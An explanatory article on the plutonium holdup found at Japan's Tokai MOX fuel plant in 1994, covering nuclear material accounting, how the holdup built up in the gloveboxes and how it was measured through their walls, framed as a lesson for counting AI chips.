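# Plutonium holdup at Japan's Tokai fuel plant, and what it suggests about counting AI chips in transit, repair and spare pools

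## The plant, its plutonium account and the meaning of holdup

In May 1994 Japanese officials acknowledged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had collected as dust inside the machinery of a nuclear fuel plant at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* put the amount at nine atomic bombs' worth. The plutonium was almost certainly there, but the operator could not measure it well enough to show that none had gone missing. The dispute raised a general question about how any account should treat things that are present but that nobody has properly counted.

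The same question arises for AI accelerators, the chips and boards built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. On the day of any count, some of the accelerators on an owner's books are in transit between sites, waiting for repair or in a pool of spares, and whoever is counting has to decide how to record them.

### The plant

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) made mixed oxide fuel, or MOX, a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide powder. The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), a state-funded body, built and ran it to supply two Japanese fast reactors, the experimental reactor Joyo and the prototype breeder reactor Monju. Breeder reactors are meant to produce more plutonium than they consume. A PNC conference abstract, *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility*, gives the plant's capability as 5 tonnes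 of MOX. Production began in 1988, and Joyo fuel production moved to PFPF from an older plant at Tokai the same year.

PNC wanted PFPF both to make fuel and to demonstrate that remotely operated, automatic equipment could mass-produce MOX, as *Advanced Material Accountancy Glove Box Assay System for Process Material at PFPF* (Maruyama, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2001) explains. Machines blended the powder, pressed it into pellets and fired the pellets in a furnace. Containers carried powder and pellets between steps. In 2000, the operator and its partners calibrated a detector using a powder container that held about 18 kilograms of MOX, including nearly 4.6 kilograms of plutonium.

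All of this happened inside gloveboxes, sealed chambers in which machines, or workers using gloves fixed in the wall, handle the plutonium. *Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility* (Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita, 2002) describes those on the pellet line. Each was a stainless steel box 3 metres long, 3 metres high and 1 metre wide, with walls 6 millimetres thick, and could weigh 6 tonnes. A tube half a metre across joined it to another glovebox that carried material along the line. Fabrication machinery, transfer devices and control units filled almost all of the space inside, so workers had little room to reach in.

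PFPF is easy to confuse with the Tokai reprocessing plant, which is on the same site and began operating in 1977. The reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts its plutonium. PFPF handles a later step, making separated plutonium into new fuel. According to JAEA, the agency that later took over both plants, plutonium from the reprocessing plant went to Joyo, Monju and a third reactor, Fugen. Some of the press confused the two plants in 1994. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) placed the 70 kilograms in the reprocessing plant, although it also located the dust in gloveboxes of "the fuel production line".

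The mix-up matters because the reprocessing plant had a separate accounting problem with a different cause. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes both problems. In January 2003 Japan reported that the plutonium measured on arrival at the reprocessing plant since 1977 was 206 kilograms less than the estimated amount in the spent fuel. A few months later Japan cut the unexplained part to 59 kilograms and attributed the rest to liquid waste, leftover fuel cladding and radioactive decay. This shortfall belongs to a separate account from PFPF's and included none of the plutonium dust in PFPF's gloveboxes.

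### How a plutonium account works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not take civil nuclear material for weapons. Much of that work is bookkeeping. Operators keep accounts for each material balance area, a zone where staff can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of everything inside. From time to time they stop and take a physical inventory of everything present. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines this inventory as the sum of all "measured or derived estimates" of the quantities on hand, so it can include material that nobody has weighed.

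The operator then compares the count with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, which is also the one that closed the period before.
- X is the sum of all increases since then, chiefly deliveries.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, chiefly shipments of finished fuel, but also material that the operator has discarded or written off to waste.
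- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. A positive MUF is a shortfall, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

How worrying a shortfall is depends first on the form of the material. Items are units with their own identity, such as a fuel assembly, a fuel pin or a labelled drum, and staff can count them and read their numbers. Bulk material is loose, such as a powder, a liquid, a gas, or a mass of pellets or other small pieces that nobody identifies one by one, so staff have to weigh and analyse it. In an area that holds only items, the IAEA expects MUF to be exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake or something worse. In an area that handles bulk material, a nonzero MUF is normal. A MOX plant takes in containers of powder and sends out finished fuel, both of which staff can count.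 Between those two points, the plant empties the containers into machines, and staff have to account for the plutonium as bulk material.

A second measure is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. It differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in processing and manufacture. Two powder containers like the one from the 2000 calibration would together hold more than one significant quantity, and 70 kilograms is nearly nine significant quantities.

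In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA also set a goal of one month for detecting the abrupt removal of a significant quantity of plutonium that has not been irradiated in a reactor since its separation, which is the kind PFPF handled. The goal is based on how quickly someone could turn stolen material into metal parts for a weapon. For MOX, the agency estimates one to three weeks, assuming the necessary workshops already exist and have been tested. The one-month goal applied in full to states where the IAEA had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity; elsewhere the agency could allow longer. The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but no longer lists the one-month figure. A full physical inventory typically takes place once a year, so inspectors also need interim checks to detect a loss within a month.

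### Measurement and its uncertainty

There are two ways to measure how much plutonium something contains. In destructive assay (the IAEA calls it destructive analysis), a laboratory weighs the item, dissolves a sample of it, typically in acid, and determines what fraction is plutonium and in which isotopes. This is accurate, but it requires an item that can be weighed and a sample that represents the whole. Nondestructive assay leaves the material where it is. Instruments outside detect the neutrons, gamma rays or heat that plutonium gives off, and a calibration against known amounts converts the reading into grams. This method is quick and works through a wall, but its error is larger.

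Because all four terms in the balance rest on measurements or estimates, MUF has an uncertainty of its own, written σMUF. It is the standard deviation that results from combining the errors in the four terms. Where those errors are independent of one another, their squares add up:

σMUF² = σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²

Evaluators then check whether MUF lies within two or three standard deviations of zero. If it does, measurement error is enough to explain the difference, but material could still be missing. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for cases where someone removes material without falsifying anything and relies on a σMUF large enough to mask the loss.

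Facilities differ widely in how closely they can balance their material accounts. The IAEA's reference values, which date from the 1970s, put the expected uncertainty at 0.5 percent for a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 4 percent for a separate scrap store and 25 percent for a separate waste store. Part of the spread comes from the form of the material, since clean powder in a standard container is easier to measure than mixed residues.

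A shortfall on paper can therefore have several causes, and the figure alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, lists three. Someone may have taken the material. It may still be in the plant but not have been measured. Or all of it may be present and measured, with error alone making some of it seem to be missing.

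### Holdup, and a small example

Holdup belongs to the second of those causes. The IAEA defines it as nuclear material that remains in and about process equipment, connecting pipes, filters and nearby work areas after a plant has shut down. It differs from the in-process inventory, which is the material moving through the system when a count takes place. An operator can run most of the in-process inventory out of the machines before the count. Lyman describes residual holdup as the powder that stays behind after that, stuck to surfaces and settled in cracks, corners and pores. Staff recover some of it when they change filters or clean equipment, but other deposits come out only when somebody takes the plant apart.

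A hypothetical example shows how holdup affects a plutonium account. A plant starts the year with 20 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 95, so its books show 25. Staff empty the machines, weigh everything they can reach and find 20 kilograms. The other 5 may all be stuck in the equipment, or 3 may be stuck and 2 stolen.

| What happened to the 5 kg | Treatment of the holdup | Ending inventory (PE) | MUF |
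|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 kg stuck | Left out | 20 kg | 5 kg |
| All 5 kg stuck | Measured and entered | 25 kg | 0 kg |
| 3 kg stuck, 2 kg taken | Left out | 20 kg | 5 kg |
| 3 kg stuck, 2 kg taken | Measured and entered | 23 kg | 2 kg |

If the operator leaves the holdup out, MUF is 5 kilograms in both cases and doesn't reveal which plant has lost 2 kilograms to theft. Once the operator measures the holdup and enters it, MUF falls to zero at the plant with no theft and to 2 kilograms at the other.

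This assumes a perfect measurement. Suppose instead that everything except the holdup has a combined uncertainty of 0.5 kilograms, or 0.5 percent of the 100 kilograms received, and that the holdup measurement has an uncertainty of 0.5 kilograms too. If the holdup is left out, a MUF of 5 kilograms is ten standard deviations from zero and raises an alarm about material that may never have left the building. Entering the holdup returns the held-up plutonium to the inventory but also adds its measurement error, which raises σMUF to about 0.7 kilograms. The 2 stolen kilograms now fall outside two standard deviations (1.4 kilograms) but inside three (2.1), so whether they raise an alarm depends on the threshold.

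In practice that error tends to be large. According to the IAEA, operators estimate holdup mainly from models of the particular plant or machine, which are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. The agency therefore advises removing as much holdup as possible from the equipment before the count starts.

### What the bookkeeper decides

Bookkeeping partly determines where the 5 kilograms on the walls appear in the material balance. IAEA accounting principles require operators to declare holdup as part of the physical inventory, but someone still has to estimate the amount. An estimate that is too low leaves the remainder in MUF, while one that is too high produces an apparent gain or hides a real loss.

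The operator can also transfer the material to retained waste, a category for material judged unrecoverable for the time being and kept in storage. Retained waste stays on the site and under safeguards, but it leaves the inventory account. If the operator in the example scraped out the 5 kilograms and transferred them to retained waste, Y would rise from 95 to 100 kilograms, the book inventory would be only 20, and MUF would be zero with an ending inventory of 20, although the plutonium had moved only a few metres. The IAEA warns about such entries, which it calls "MUF tuners" when they can be used to adjust MUF to a convenient value, because an unverified write-off to waste can hide a theft as easily as record a clean-up.

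Published totals can blur the difference further. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear policy, examined a national account that used a single category for changes from internal processes, including transfers to retained waste. The category showed a decrease of 9 kilograms for fuel fabrication and 4 kilograms for the Tokai reprocessing plant. CNIC reasonably complained that the figures meant little in that form because readers could not separate the waste from the material unaccounted for.

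The choice also affects later years, because each ending inventory becomes the next beginning inventory. If the operator leaves out the 5 kilograms and no more plutonium sticks to the machines, the next year's MUF is zero, and the old shortfall appears only in the cumulative MUF, the running sum over successive periods. If staff clean the machines in that second year and record what they find, that year's MUF is minus 5 kilograms and the cumulative MUF returns to zero. But if the machines stay dirty and each year's production adds to the deposit, every year has a new shortfall and the cumulative MUF grows. At PFPF, it had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994, according to Lyman.

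## How powder collected in the gloveboxes and reached about 70 kilograms

The shortfall at PFPF grew because a little of the powder that entered the line stayed in the machines, and the cleaning before each count removed only part of it. Dry MOX powder is very fine and clings to whatever it touches, so this could happen without anyone making a mistake.

### Where the powder escaped

Durst, Ehinger and colleagues (2007), in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New TRU Fuel Fabrication Facilities*, describe how the plant turned MOX powder into fuel rods. The powder arrived in canisters holding up to four cans each, either from a conversion plant on the Tokai site or from foreign suppliers. Machines inside the gloveboxes blended it with depleted uranium to set the plutonium content, which ranged from 2 to 30 percent depending on the fuel, and sometimes milled it. After the powder was pressed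 into pellets, a furnace sintered them, fusing their grains into a hard ceramic, and a grinder trimmed them to size. Other machines stacked the finished pellets in metal rods and welded the ends shut.

Most of the dust probably came from the early steps, when machines emptied the cans, blended and milled the powder, and fed it to the press. Sintered pellets shed much less, but the grinder turns the outer layer of each one back into dust. In IAEA proceedings from a 1999 symposium, the operator of MELOX, a French MOX plant, describes a new grinding line with a dust-removal system to recover as much of this powder as possible. MELOX also treats its scrap and feeds it back into the blending steps. Recycling scrap this way sends the same plutonium through the dusty early steps more than once.

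Tokai also had a stock of plutonium-bearing scrap from decades of MOX work. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites press reports from the mid-1990s that put the scrap at 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium, and treats it as a separate accounting problem from the deposits in PFPF's gloveboxes.

Escaped powder can spread through a glovebox and stick to its surfaces. *Development and Implementation of GloveBox Cleanout Assistance Tool (BCAT)* (Nakamura, Nakamichi and colleagues, 2017) reports that individual grains at the Tokai conversion plant average less than 0.1 micrometres across, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Ventilation keeps the pressure inside a glovebox below that of the room so that any leak draws air inward, and even this slow airflow can lift the grains and spread them around the box. Grains that touch a surface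 tend to stay there because the force holding a small particle to a wall is roughly proportional to its diameter, while its weight is proportional to the cube of its diameter. A grain one-tenth as wide therefore weighs a thousandth as much but is held with about a tenth of the force.

*Material Control for a Reprocessing Plant*, a study by Rundquist, Bray and colleagues (1976) for the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, lists cracks and pores, poorly circulated parts of the equipment, glovebox walls and floors, and air filters and their ducts among the places where plutonium collects. PNC's eventual remedy also points to escaping powder as the cause of the buildup. Uematsu and colleagues report that the replacement pellet line had a powder recovery system to stop MOX from scattering.

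### What cleaning could reach

An operator can empty a plant in two stages, which Rundquist and colleagues call runout and cleanout. In a runout, the operator stops adding material and lets the machines process what they already contain. In a cleanout, staff flush out as much of the remainder as they can. For a model MOX plant, the study assumed that 18 kilograms of plutonium would remain after runout and 6 after cleanout, so routine cleaning would recover 12 kilograms. Only complete dismantling would remove the last 6, the residual holdup.

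Stopping after the runout, without a cleanout, would make the account much less certain. In the study's example of a count every two months, holdup contributed about half of the variance in material unaccounted for (σMUF²) after a runout alone, compared with about a tenth after a cleanout.

Some deposits form inside the machines and others around them, often on the glovebox floor. Nakamura and colleagues report that the loose powder outside the machines takes more time and effort to find and recover than the deposits inside. At the conversion plant, layers of lead, boron-loaded plastic and steel shield the gloveboxes, and the thick glass windows are only 43 centimetres square. Staff there traditionally used the operating history and their knowledge of the equipment to predict where powder had collected. A trial neutron survey pointed to two gloveboxes where they had not expected holdup, and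 inside they found small deposits from solution that had dripped from a pipe.

*A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF*, by PNC staff members Takahashi, Seya and Hirata (1990), reported that complete cleaning was difficult in practice because the equipment was not easy to overhaul. Even the gloveboxes that the operator retired from 1996 onwards contained up to about 1 kilogram of MOX powder each, according to Uematsu and colleagues. That is far less than the average glovebox held in 1994, so staff probably recovered much of the deposit before dismantling began. How much powder counts as residual therefore depends partly on how much time and effort the operator is willing to put into cleaning.

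### What the designers expected

PFPF's designers allowed for some holdup. When they planned the plant in the mid-1980s, officials estimated that about 1.5 kilograms of nuclear material could get stuck in each glovebox, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. With 17 gloveboxes, that came to about 25 kilograms. After the true amount became public, one official argued that nobody could have predicted it because there was no previous experience, Nuclear Monitor reported.

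That defence is only partly convincing. Rundquist and colleagues had described the mechanism 12 years before the plant started up, and had warned that the builders of existing plutonium plants had given little or no thought to measuring holdup. PNC also had experience with MOX, since its older fuel plant at Tokai had been operating since 1972. The experience it lacked must have been with the new equipment. *An Introduction of Automated MOX Facility, PFPF* (Nakano, Ohtani and colleagues, 1989) describes a fully automated plant in which a computer-controlled transfer system linked the machines.

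The amount was harder to foresee than the mechanism. The 1976 study assumed that residual holdup levels off at a roughly constant amount, regardless of how much material the plant processes. Its estimate of 6 kilograms, with a plausible range of 4 to 8, was for a plant that made 200 tonnes of fuel a year. PFPF's fast-reactor line could make only about 4 tonnes a year, although its fuel contained much more plutonium per tonne. The designers' estimate of 1.5 kilograms per glovebox also looks like a fixed allowance, with no yearly growth.

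A French operator later underestimated its holdup by an even larger factor. When the MOX plant at Cadarache closed in 2004 after 43 years, its operator, Areva, expected to find about 8 kilograms of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, clean-up crews had already collected 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission projected a total of up to 39, according to Kuperman and colleagues. They see this as a failure of the plant's accounting system. Cadarache's decades of operation also weaken the argument that inexperience alone explains PFPF's low estimate.

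### From 20 kilograms to 70

PFPF became operational in October 1988, and engineers and IAEA inspectors soon noticed the build-up. An inspection in 1990 showed about 20 kilograms of held-up plutonium, according to The Christian Science Monitor. This was less than the designers' total of 25 kilograms, but Takahashi and colleagues were already describing the holdup as "not negligible" for safeguards inspections. By May 1994 the holdup had reached about 70 kilograms.

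The 70 kilograms built up over the five years and seven months after start-up, an average of about 12.5 kilograms, or roughly one and a half significant quantities, a year. At that rate, the holdup would have passed the designers' total after two years. By 1994 it was nearly three times what they had expected.

If the 1990 inspection took place in mid-year, the accumulation grew by an average of about 12 kilograms a year before it and 13 afterwards. Officials said in 1994 that the accumulation had soared in the last year, according to Nuclear Monitor. Both can be true, because the later figure is a four-year average and could include several slower years followed by a jump.

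These amounts were small compared with what the line could process. A container of PFPF powder used for calibration in 2000 was about a quarter plutonium. If that was typical, the fast-reactor line would have handled about 1 tonne of plutonium a year at full capacity, and 12.5 kilograms would be a little over 1 percent of it. The share would have been higher in years when the line ran below capacity. At 12.5 kilograms a year, 70 kilograms could have accumulated in under six years.

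The deposits were also very uneven. Just three of the 17 gloveboxes held about 43 kilograms between them:

| Gloveboxes | Designers' estimate | Held up in 1994 | Average per glovebox in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three fullest | 4.5 kg | 43 kg | 14.3 kg |
| The other 14 | 21 kg | 29.5 kg | 2.1 kg |
| All 17 | 25.5 kg | 72.5 kg | 4.3 kg |

The press figures in the table add up to 2.5 kilograms more than the 70 kilograms that officials acknowledged. Rounding may explain part of the difference. The amounts in the gloveboxes were also measured through the walls, with an error larger than 2.5 kilograms. They need not exactly match the 69 kilograms of cumulative MUF, since that figure is a difference calculated in the accounts.

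Fourteen of the gloveboxes held about 40 percent more plutonium than the designers had estimated. The other three averaged nearly ten times the estimate, and each held about as much plutonium as three full powder containers. If those three had been like the rest, the plant would have held about 36 kilograms, still above the estimate but only half of what it actually held. The press reports do not name the machines in the three boxes. Machines that handled loose powder are the most likely candidates, but a fault in one machine design could have produced the same pattern.

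### Why cleaning twice a year did not keep up

Staff cleaned the gloveboxes twice a year, so they would have cleaned them about 11 times between start-up and May 1994. To reach 70 kilograms, the amount left behind had to grow by an average of about 6 kilograms from one cleaning to the next.

Regular cleaning does not always lead to endless growth. Suppose 10 kilograms of plutonium settle in the equipment between cleanings, and each cleaning removes half of everything present, old and new. If H is the amount left after a cleaning, then:

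H(new) = 0.5 × (H(old) + 10)

If the plant starts clean, 5 kilograms remain after the first cleaning, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third. The amount left approaches 10 kilograms but never passes it, because each cleaning removes more when the deposit is larger.

Now suppose 10 kilograms of powder settle between cleanings, 4 where staff can reach them and 6 inside machines that nobody takes apart. Each cleaning removes 4 kilograms and leaves another 6, so the total left behind is 6 kilograms after the first cleaning, 12 after the second and 66 after the eleventh. These figures are hypothetical, but the result is close to what happened at PFPF, where holdup rose from about 20 kilograms in 1990 to about 70 in 1994.

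More frequent or more thorough cleaning would have exposed workers to more radiation and interrupted production. At the conversion plant, which is also cleaned out twice a year, staff have only a limited number of days to clean before each count. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the work increases radiation exposure, raises the risk of contamination and slightly damages the rubber gloves. PNC had automated PFPF largely to reduce workers' radiation exposure, and longer cleaning would have undone some of that benefit. Takahashi and colleagues wrote that cleaning for inspections greatly disturbed the plant's operation while there was no way to measure the holdup in place.

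PNC therefore looked for a way to measure the plutonium through the glovebox walls, and in 1990 it began using a neutron detector called the Glove Box Assay System (GBAS). A good enough measurement would have let the operator include the deposits in the inventory without stopping the line to recover them. But the deposits kept growing.

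## Measuring plutonium through the glovebox wall

Takahashi and colleagues reported early trials in which PNC staff evaluated a hand-held neutron detector for measuring the deposits in place. Neutrons work well for this because they pass through steel and dense powder with little loss, although hydrogen-rich plastics slow them and boron absorbs them. It is harder to determine which neutrons come from plutonium and how many grams they represent.

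### Counting neutrons that arrive together

Some plutonium isotopes occasionally undergo spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without anything hitting it and can release several neutrons at almost the same moment. In plutonium-240, the isotope that matters most here, about 7 percent of these fissions release no neutrons, 23 percent release one, 33 percent release two and 37 percent release three or more (Ensslin, Harker and colleagues, 1998, *Application Guide to Neutron Multiplicity Counting*). Roughly 70 percent therefore produce at least one pair.

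Plutonium oxide also gives off neutrons one at a time, when alpha particles from decaying plutonium and americium strike light nuclei in the powder, such as oxygen. The rate depends partly on impurities. Counting only neutrons that arrive close together separates the fission neutrons from these single ones.

The detectors are tubes of helium-3, a rare form of helium that readily absorbs slow neutrons and produces an electrical pulse each time. Fission neutrons are too fast for it, so the tubes sit inside slabs of polyethylene, a plastic whose hydrogen slows neutrons through repeated collisions. A neutron can wander in the plastic for tens of microseconds before a tube absorbs it. Two neutrons from the same fission therefore rarely register at the same instant, and the electronics have to allow for the gap. *Neutron coincidence methods*, a University of Liverpool teaching page, describes a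 typical sequence:

1. A neutron arrives and starts the clock.
2. After a short delay, which lets the detector settle, a counter records all the pulses in a brief window. Some come from the first neutron's partners and some from unrelated neutrons that happened to arrive then.
3. After a much longer wait, when any partners have gone, the counter records the pulses in a second window of the same length. These come only from unrelated neutrons.
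4. Subtracting the second count from the first leaves the true coincidences.

A pair counts only if the tubes catch both neutrons. Detectors that catch 10 percent of all neutrons catch both members of a pair about 1 percent of the time. Because the pair rate depends on the square of the efficiency, a drop in efficiency from 10 to 9.5 percent lowers the pair rate by nearly 10 percent. Coincidence counting screens out stray neutrons well but is sensitive to anything that changes the efficiency, including the position of the powder.

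### From pairs to grams of plutonium

The pair rate depends almost entirely on the isotopes with even mass numbers: plutonium-238, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242. Analysts express their combined signal as an effective mass, the amount of pure plutonium-240 that would produce the same rate:

effective mass = 2.52 × Pu-238 + Pu-240 + 1.68 × Pu-242

A gram of plutonium-238 produces 2.52 times as many coincidences as a gram of plutonium-240, and a gram of plutonium-242 produces 1.68 times as many. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 rarely fission on their own, so the formula omits them, although plutonium-239 usually makes up most of the material.

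A MOX container from PFPF, labelled R159, shows how the calculation works. It held 4,886.5 grams of plutonium, of which 64 percent was plutonium-239.

| Isotope | Share of plutonium | Mass | Weight in formula | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu-238 | 1.187% | 58.0 g | 2.52 | 146.2 g |
| Pu-240 | 24.486% | 1,196.5 g | 1 | 1,196.5 g |
| Pu-242 | 4.189% | 204.7 g | 1.68 | 343.9 g |
| Total | | | | 1,686.6 g |

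Maruyama and colleagues measured this container in September 2000 to calibrate a related PFPF instrument, which measures plutonium in transfer containers and not holdup.

In a real measurement the calculation runs the other way. The detector gives the effective mass, and the analyst divides it by the effective fraction, which is the same formula applied to the isotopes' shares:

total plutonium = effective mass ÷ (2.52 × f238 + f240 + 1.68 × f242)

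For R159 the fraction is 0.3451, and dividing 1,686.6 grams by it gives the total of about 4,887 grams. The shares must come from another source, such as laboratory analysis, gamma-ray measurements or the operator's records.

Assuming the wrong isotopic composition can cause a large error in the plutonium estimate. *Portable Gamma-Ray Holdup and Attributes Measurements of High- and Variable-Burnup Plutonium* (Wenz, Russo and colleagues, 1991) lists reference samples ranging from nearly pure plutonium-239, bred in briefly irradiated fuel, to plutonium from fuel that spent much longer in a reactor. Their effective fractions run from about 0.06 to 0.37. One gram of effective mass could therefore represent 16 grams of the first kind or less than 3 grams of the second.

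PFPF's material varied much less. Among the containers in the 2000 calibration, the effective fraction ranged from 0.338 to 0.358, so using the wrong container's composition would shift a result by 6 percent at most. But the composition of holdup is harder to determine than that of a labelled container, because dust from several years of production can mix in one glovebox.

### The Glove Box Assay System

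PNC and the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory developed GBAS together, and the plant began using it in May 1990. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes a pair of polyethylene slabs containing helium-3 tubes, one for each side of the glovebox. A portable lifter moved the slabs in steps until they had covered the whole box. A larger slab catches more neutrons but is harder to move, so the designers had to balance efficiency against size and weight. They used computer simulations of neutron paths to choose the design and help calibrate it.

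Each measurement gave one figure for an entire glovebox, 3 metres tall and either 3 or 6 metres wide. To convert the pair rate to grams, staff had to know how many pairs a gram of plutonium would produce in that particular box, because its machinery scattered and absorbed neutrons. They could not empty the box, so they calibrated the measurement with the holdup still inside.

First they placed MOX containing a known amount of plutonium in the glovebox and measured it. Then they took the MOX out and repeated the measurement. The difference between the two rates came from the known plutonium, and the second rate came from the holdup. If M is the effective mass they added, R1 the pair rate with it and R2 the rate without it, then the holdup H is:

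H = M × R2 ÷ (R1 − R2)

Suppose the added MOX has an effective mass of 2 kilograms and the rate is 150 pairs a second with it and 100 without. The added MOX accounts for 50 pairs a second, or 25 per kilogram, so the 100 pairs a second from the holdup correspond to an effective mass of 4 kilograms. This calculation relies on a gram of dust in the machinery producing the same signal as a gram of added MOX. After calibration, staff could repeat the measurement without adding MOX.

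Menlove, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Safeguards Instrumentation for Continuous, Unattended Monitoring in Plutonium Fuel Fabrication Plants*, found that the calibrations varied by only about 5 percent on average across all the gloveboxes, even though some contained blenders and others grinders, furnaces or filters. Moving the slabs over the whole surface had averaged out most of the differences in scattering.

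Menlove and colleagues concluded that IAEA inspectors could treat the holdup as verified inventory. Inspectors would give each glovebox a sample number and include it in their monthly checks, which would eliminate a large source of uncertainty in the inventory. They would, in effect, account for a glovebox full of loose powder somewhat as they would for an item. But the 5 percent figure describes how well the calibrations agreed with one another. An error common to all of them would not affect that agreement, so the figure does not show how close the measured holdup was to the true amount.

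The operator used GBAS for its own accounts, and inspectors used it to verify them. Sharing it avoided the need for a second set of detectors, but a calibration fault could affect the operator's declaration and the inspectors' check in the same way.

### The gamma-ray comparison

Before the neutron calibration, staff measured most of the gloveboxes with a portable gamma-ray detector, which gave them a partly independent check. They placed its shielded sodium iodide crystal at the centre of each glove port. A 3-metre-wide box had 36 ports and a 6-metre box had 72. They counted gamma rays for 50 to 100 seconds at each port, averaged the results over the box and calculated how much plutonium-239 it held. They then divided that amount by the isotope's share of the plutonium, as declared by the operator, to get the total plutonium.

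Gamma rays have much more trouble than neutrons getting out of a machine. Wenz and colleagues looked at the equipment in each box, estimated how much steel stood between the deposit and the detector, and multiplied the reading accordingly:

| Estimated thickness of steel | Correction factor |
|---|---|
| 3 mm | 1.23 |
| 6 mm | 1.51 |
| 10 mm | 2.00 |
| 16 mm (furnace) | 3 |

If analysts assumed a box had 6 millimetres of steel when it had 10, they would apply a correction factor of 1.51 instead of 2, and their result would be about a quarter too low. Wenz and colleagues put the uncertainty in these factors at about 25 percent.

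Americium-241 caused a second problem. It builds up in stored plutonium as plutonium-241 decays, and it emits gamma rays in the same energy range that the team used to measure plutonium-239. A sodium iodide crystal cannot separate the two signals, and the overlap can inflate a result by 100 percent or more. The team therefore calibrated the detector with four plutonium standards of different compositions. They then compared spectra by eye and used the standard that most resembled two samples of PFPF's MOX. They estimated that variations in composition still left an error of about 10 percent.

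On average, the gamma-ray method gave 1.17 times as much plutonium as GBAS. The standard deviation of the ratio across boxes was 28 percent. Wenz and colleagues estimated the neutron measurement's error at about 10 percent and attributed the spread to the gamma-ray measurement.

That reading is reasonable. If the errors are independent, 25 percent for the steel, 10 percent for the composition and 10 percent for the neutron result combine to about 29 percent, almost exactly the observed spread. But the comparison is a weak test of the 10 percent neutron estimate, because the expected spread would be 31 percent with a neutron error of 15 percent and 27 percent with no neutron error. It could have revealed a factor-of-two mistake in GBAS, but not an error of 10 or 15 percent.

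The team then reanalysed the same gamma-ray data with a method that needs only one standard and uses three energy windows. Most of the signal in the lowest window, 181 to 235 kiloelectronvolts (keV), comes from uranium-237, a decay product of plutonium-241. The count in that window determines how much to subtract from the middle window, 300 to 375 keV, to remove its uranium-237 signal. After that, only americium and plutonium-239 contribute to the middle window and to the main one, 375 to 450 keV.

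Write A and P for the americium and plutonium-239 counts in the main window. Each isotope emits gamma rays in a known proportion between the two windows, so the corrected middle count is yA + zP, where y and z are those proportions. The main count is A + P. That gives two equations and two unknowns:

A = (middle count − z × main count) ÷ (y − z)

P = main count − A

The new analysis used the same measurements, but it lowered the average gamma-to-neutron ratio from 1.17 to 0.91 and widened its spread to 35 percent. Steel absorbs low-energy gamma rays more strongly, so adding the two extra windows made the result more dependent on the guesses about thickness. The gamma-ray data therefore could not establish whether GBAS as a whole read somewhat high or low.

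### Which errors average out

The electronics contributed little to the error. Menlove and colleagues report that PFPF's neutron counters repeated their readings of a control source to within 0.1 percent over two years. The plant's fuel assembly counter, which worked on the same principle, was accurate to better than 1 percent because the assemblies had a well-defined composition and good standards existed for them. Plutonium in a glovebox was harder to measure because nobody knew exactly where it was or what surrounded it.

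The measurement depends on where the powder sits, because the slabs catch more neutrons from powder near them than from powder in the middle of the box. Placing slabs on both sides partly compensates, since powder farther from one is closer to the other, and moving the slabs over the surface also helps. A thick lump can also produce a higher pair rate per gram than a thin layer, because neutrons from one fission trigger others more readily in a lump.

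Neighbouring gloveboxes are another source of error. Neutrons from the next box reach the slabs whether or not the reference MOX is in place, so they cancel out of R1 − R2 and barely affect the calibration. But they remain in R2, where they add to the calculated holdup. If 10 of the 100 pairs a second in the earlier example come from the next box, the true effective mass is 3.6 kilograms and the result of 4 kilograms is 11 percent too high.

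The error grows as the deposits grow, and it is worst for a fairly clean box next to a dirty one. In 1994, PFPF's three fullest gloveboxes held an average of 14.3 kilograms of plutonium each. If 3 percent of the signal from one of them reached the slabs around a neighbour, it would add about 0.4 kilograms to the neighbour's result, or a fifth of what each of the other 14 boxes held on average.

How much such errors affect the plant's total depends on whether they are independent from box to box. Suppose each of n boxes has an independent relative error r and holds an amount h. The relative error of the total is then:

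r × √(sum of h²) ÷ (sum of h)

If each reading has an independent error of 10 percent and the 17 boxes are equally full, the error in the total is 2.4 percent, because readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. With the uneven amounts of 1994, it is about 3.6 percent, because most of the total depends on three measurements. But if every reading is 10 percent low for the same reason, the total is also 10 percent low, however many boxes there are. A shared error of 10 to 15 percent on 69 kilograms is 7 to 10 kilograms, roughly one significant quantity.

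Few of the errors at PFPF fall entirely on one side of this line:

- **Position.** Deposits lie in different places in different boxes, so much of this error is independent. But if powder tends to settle low down or deep inside machines, and staff put the reference MOX somewhere easier to reach, all the results will be wrong in the same direction.
- **Neighbouring boxes.** The amount varies, but the effect always makes the result too high. It therefore accumulates in the total, which counts some of the plutonium twice.
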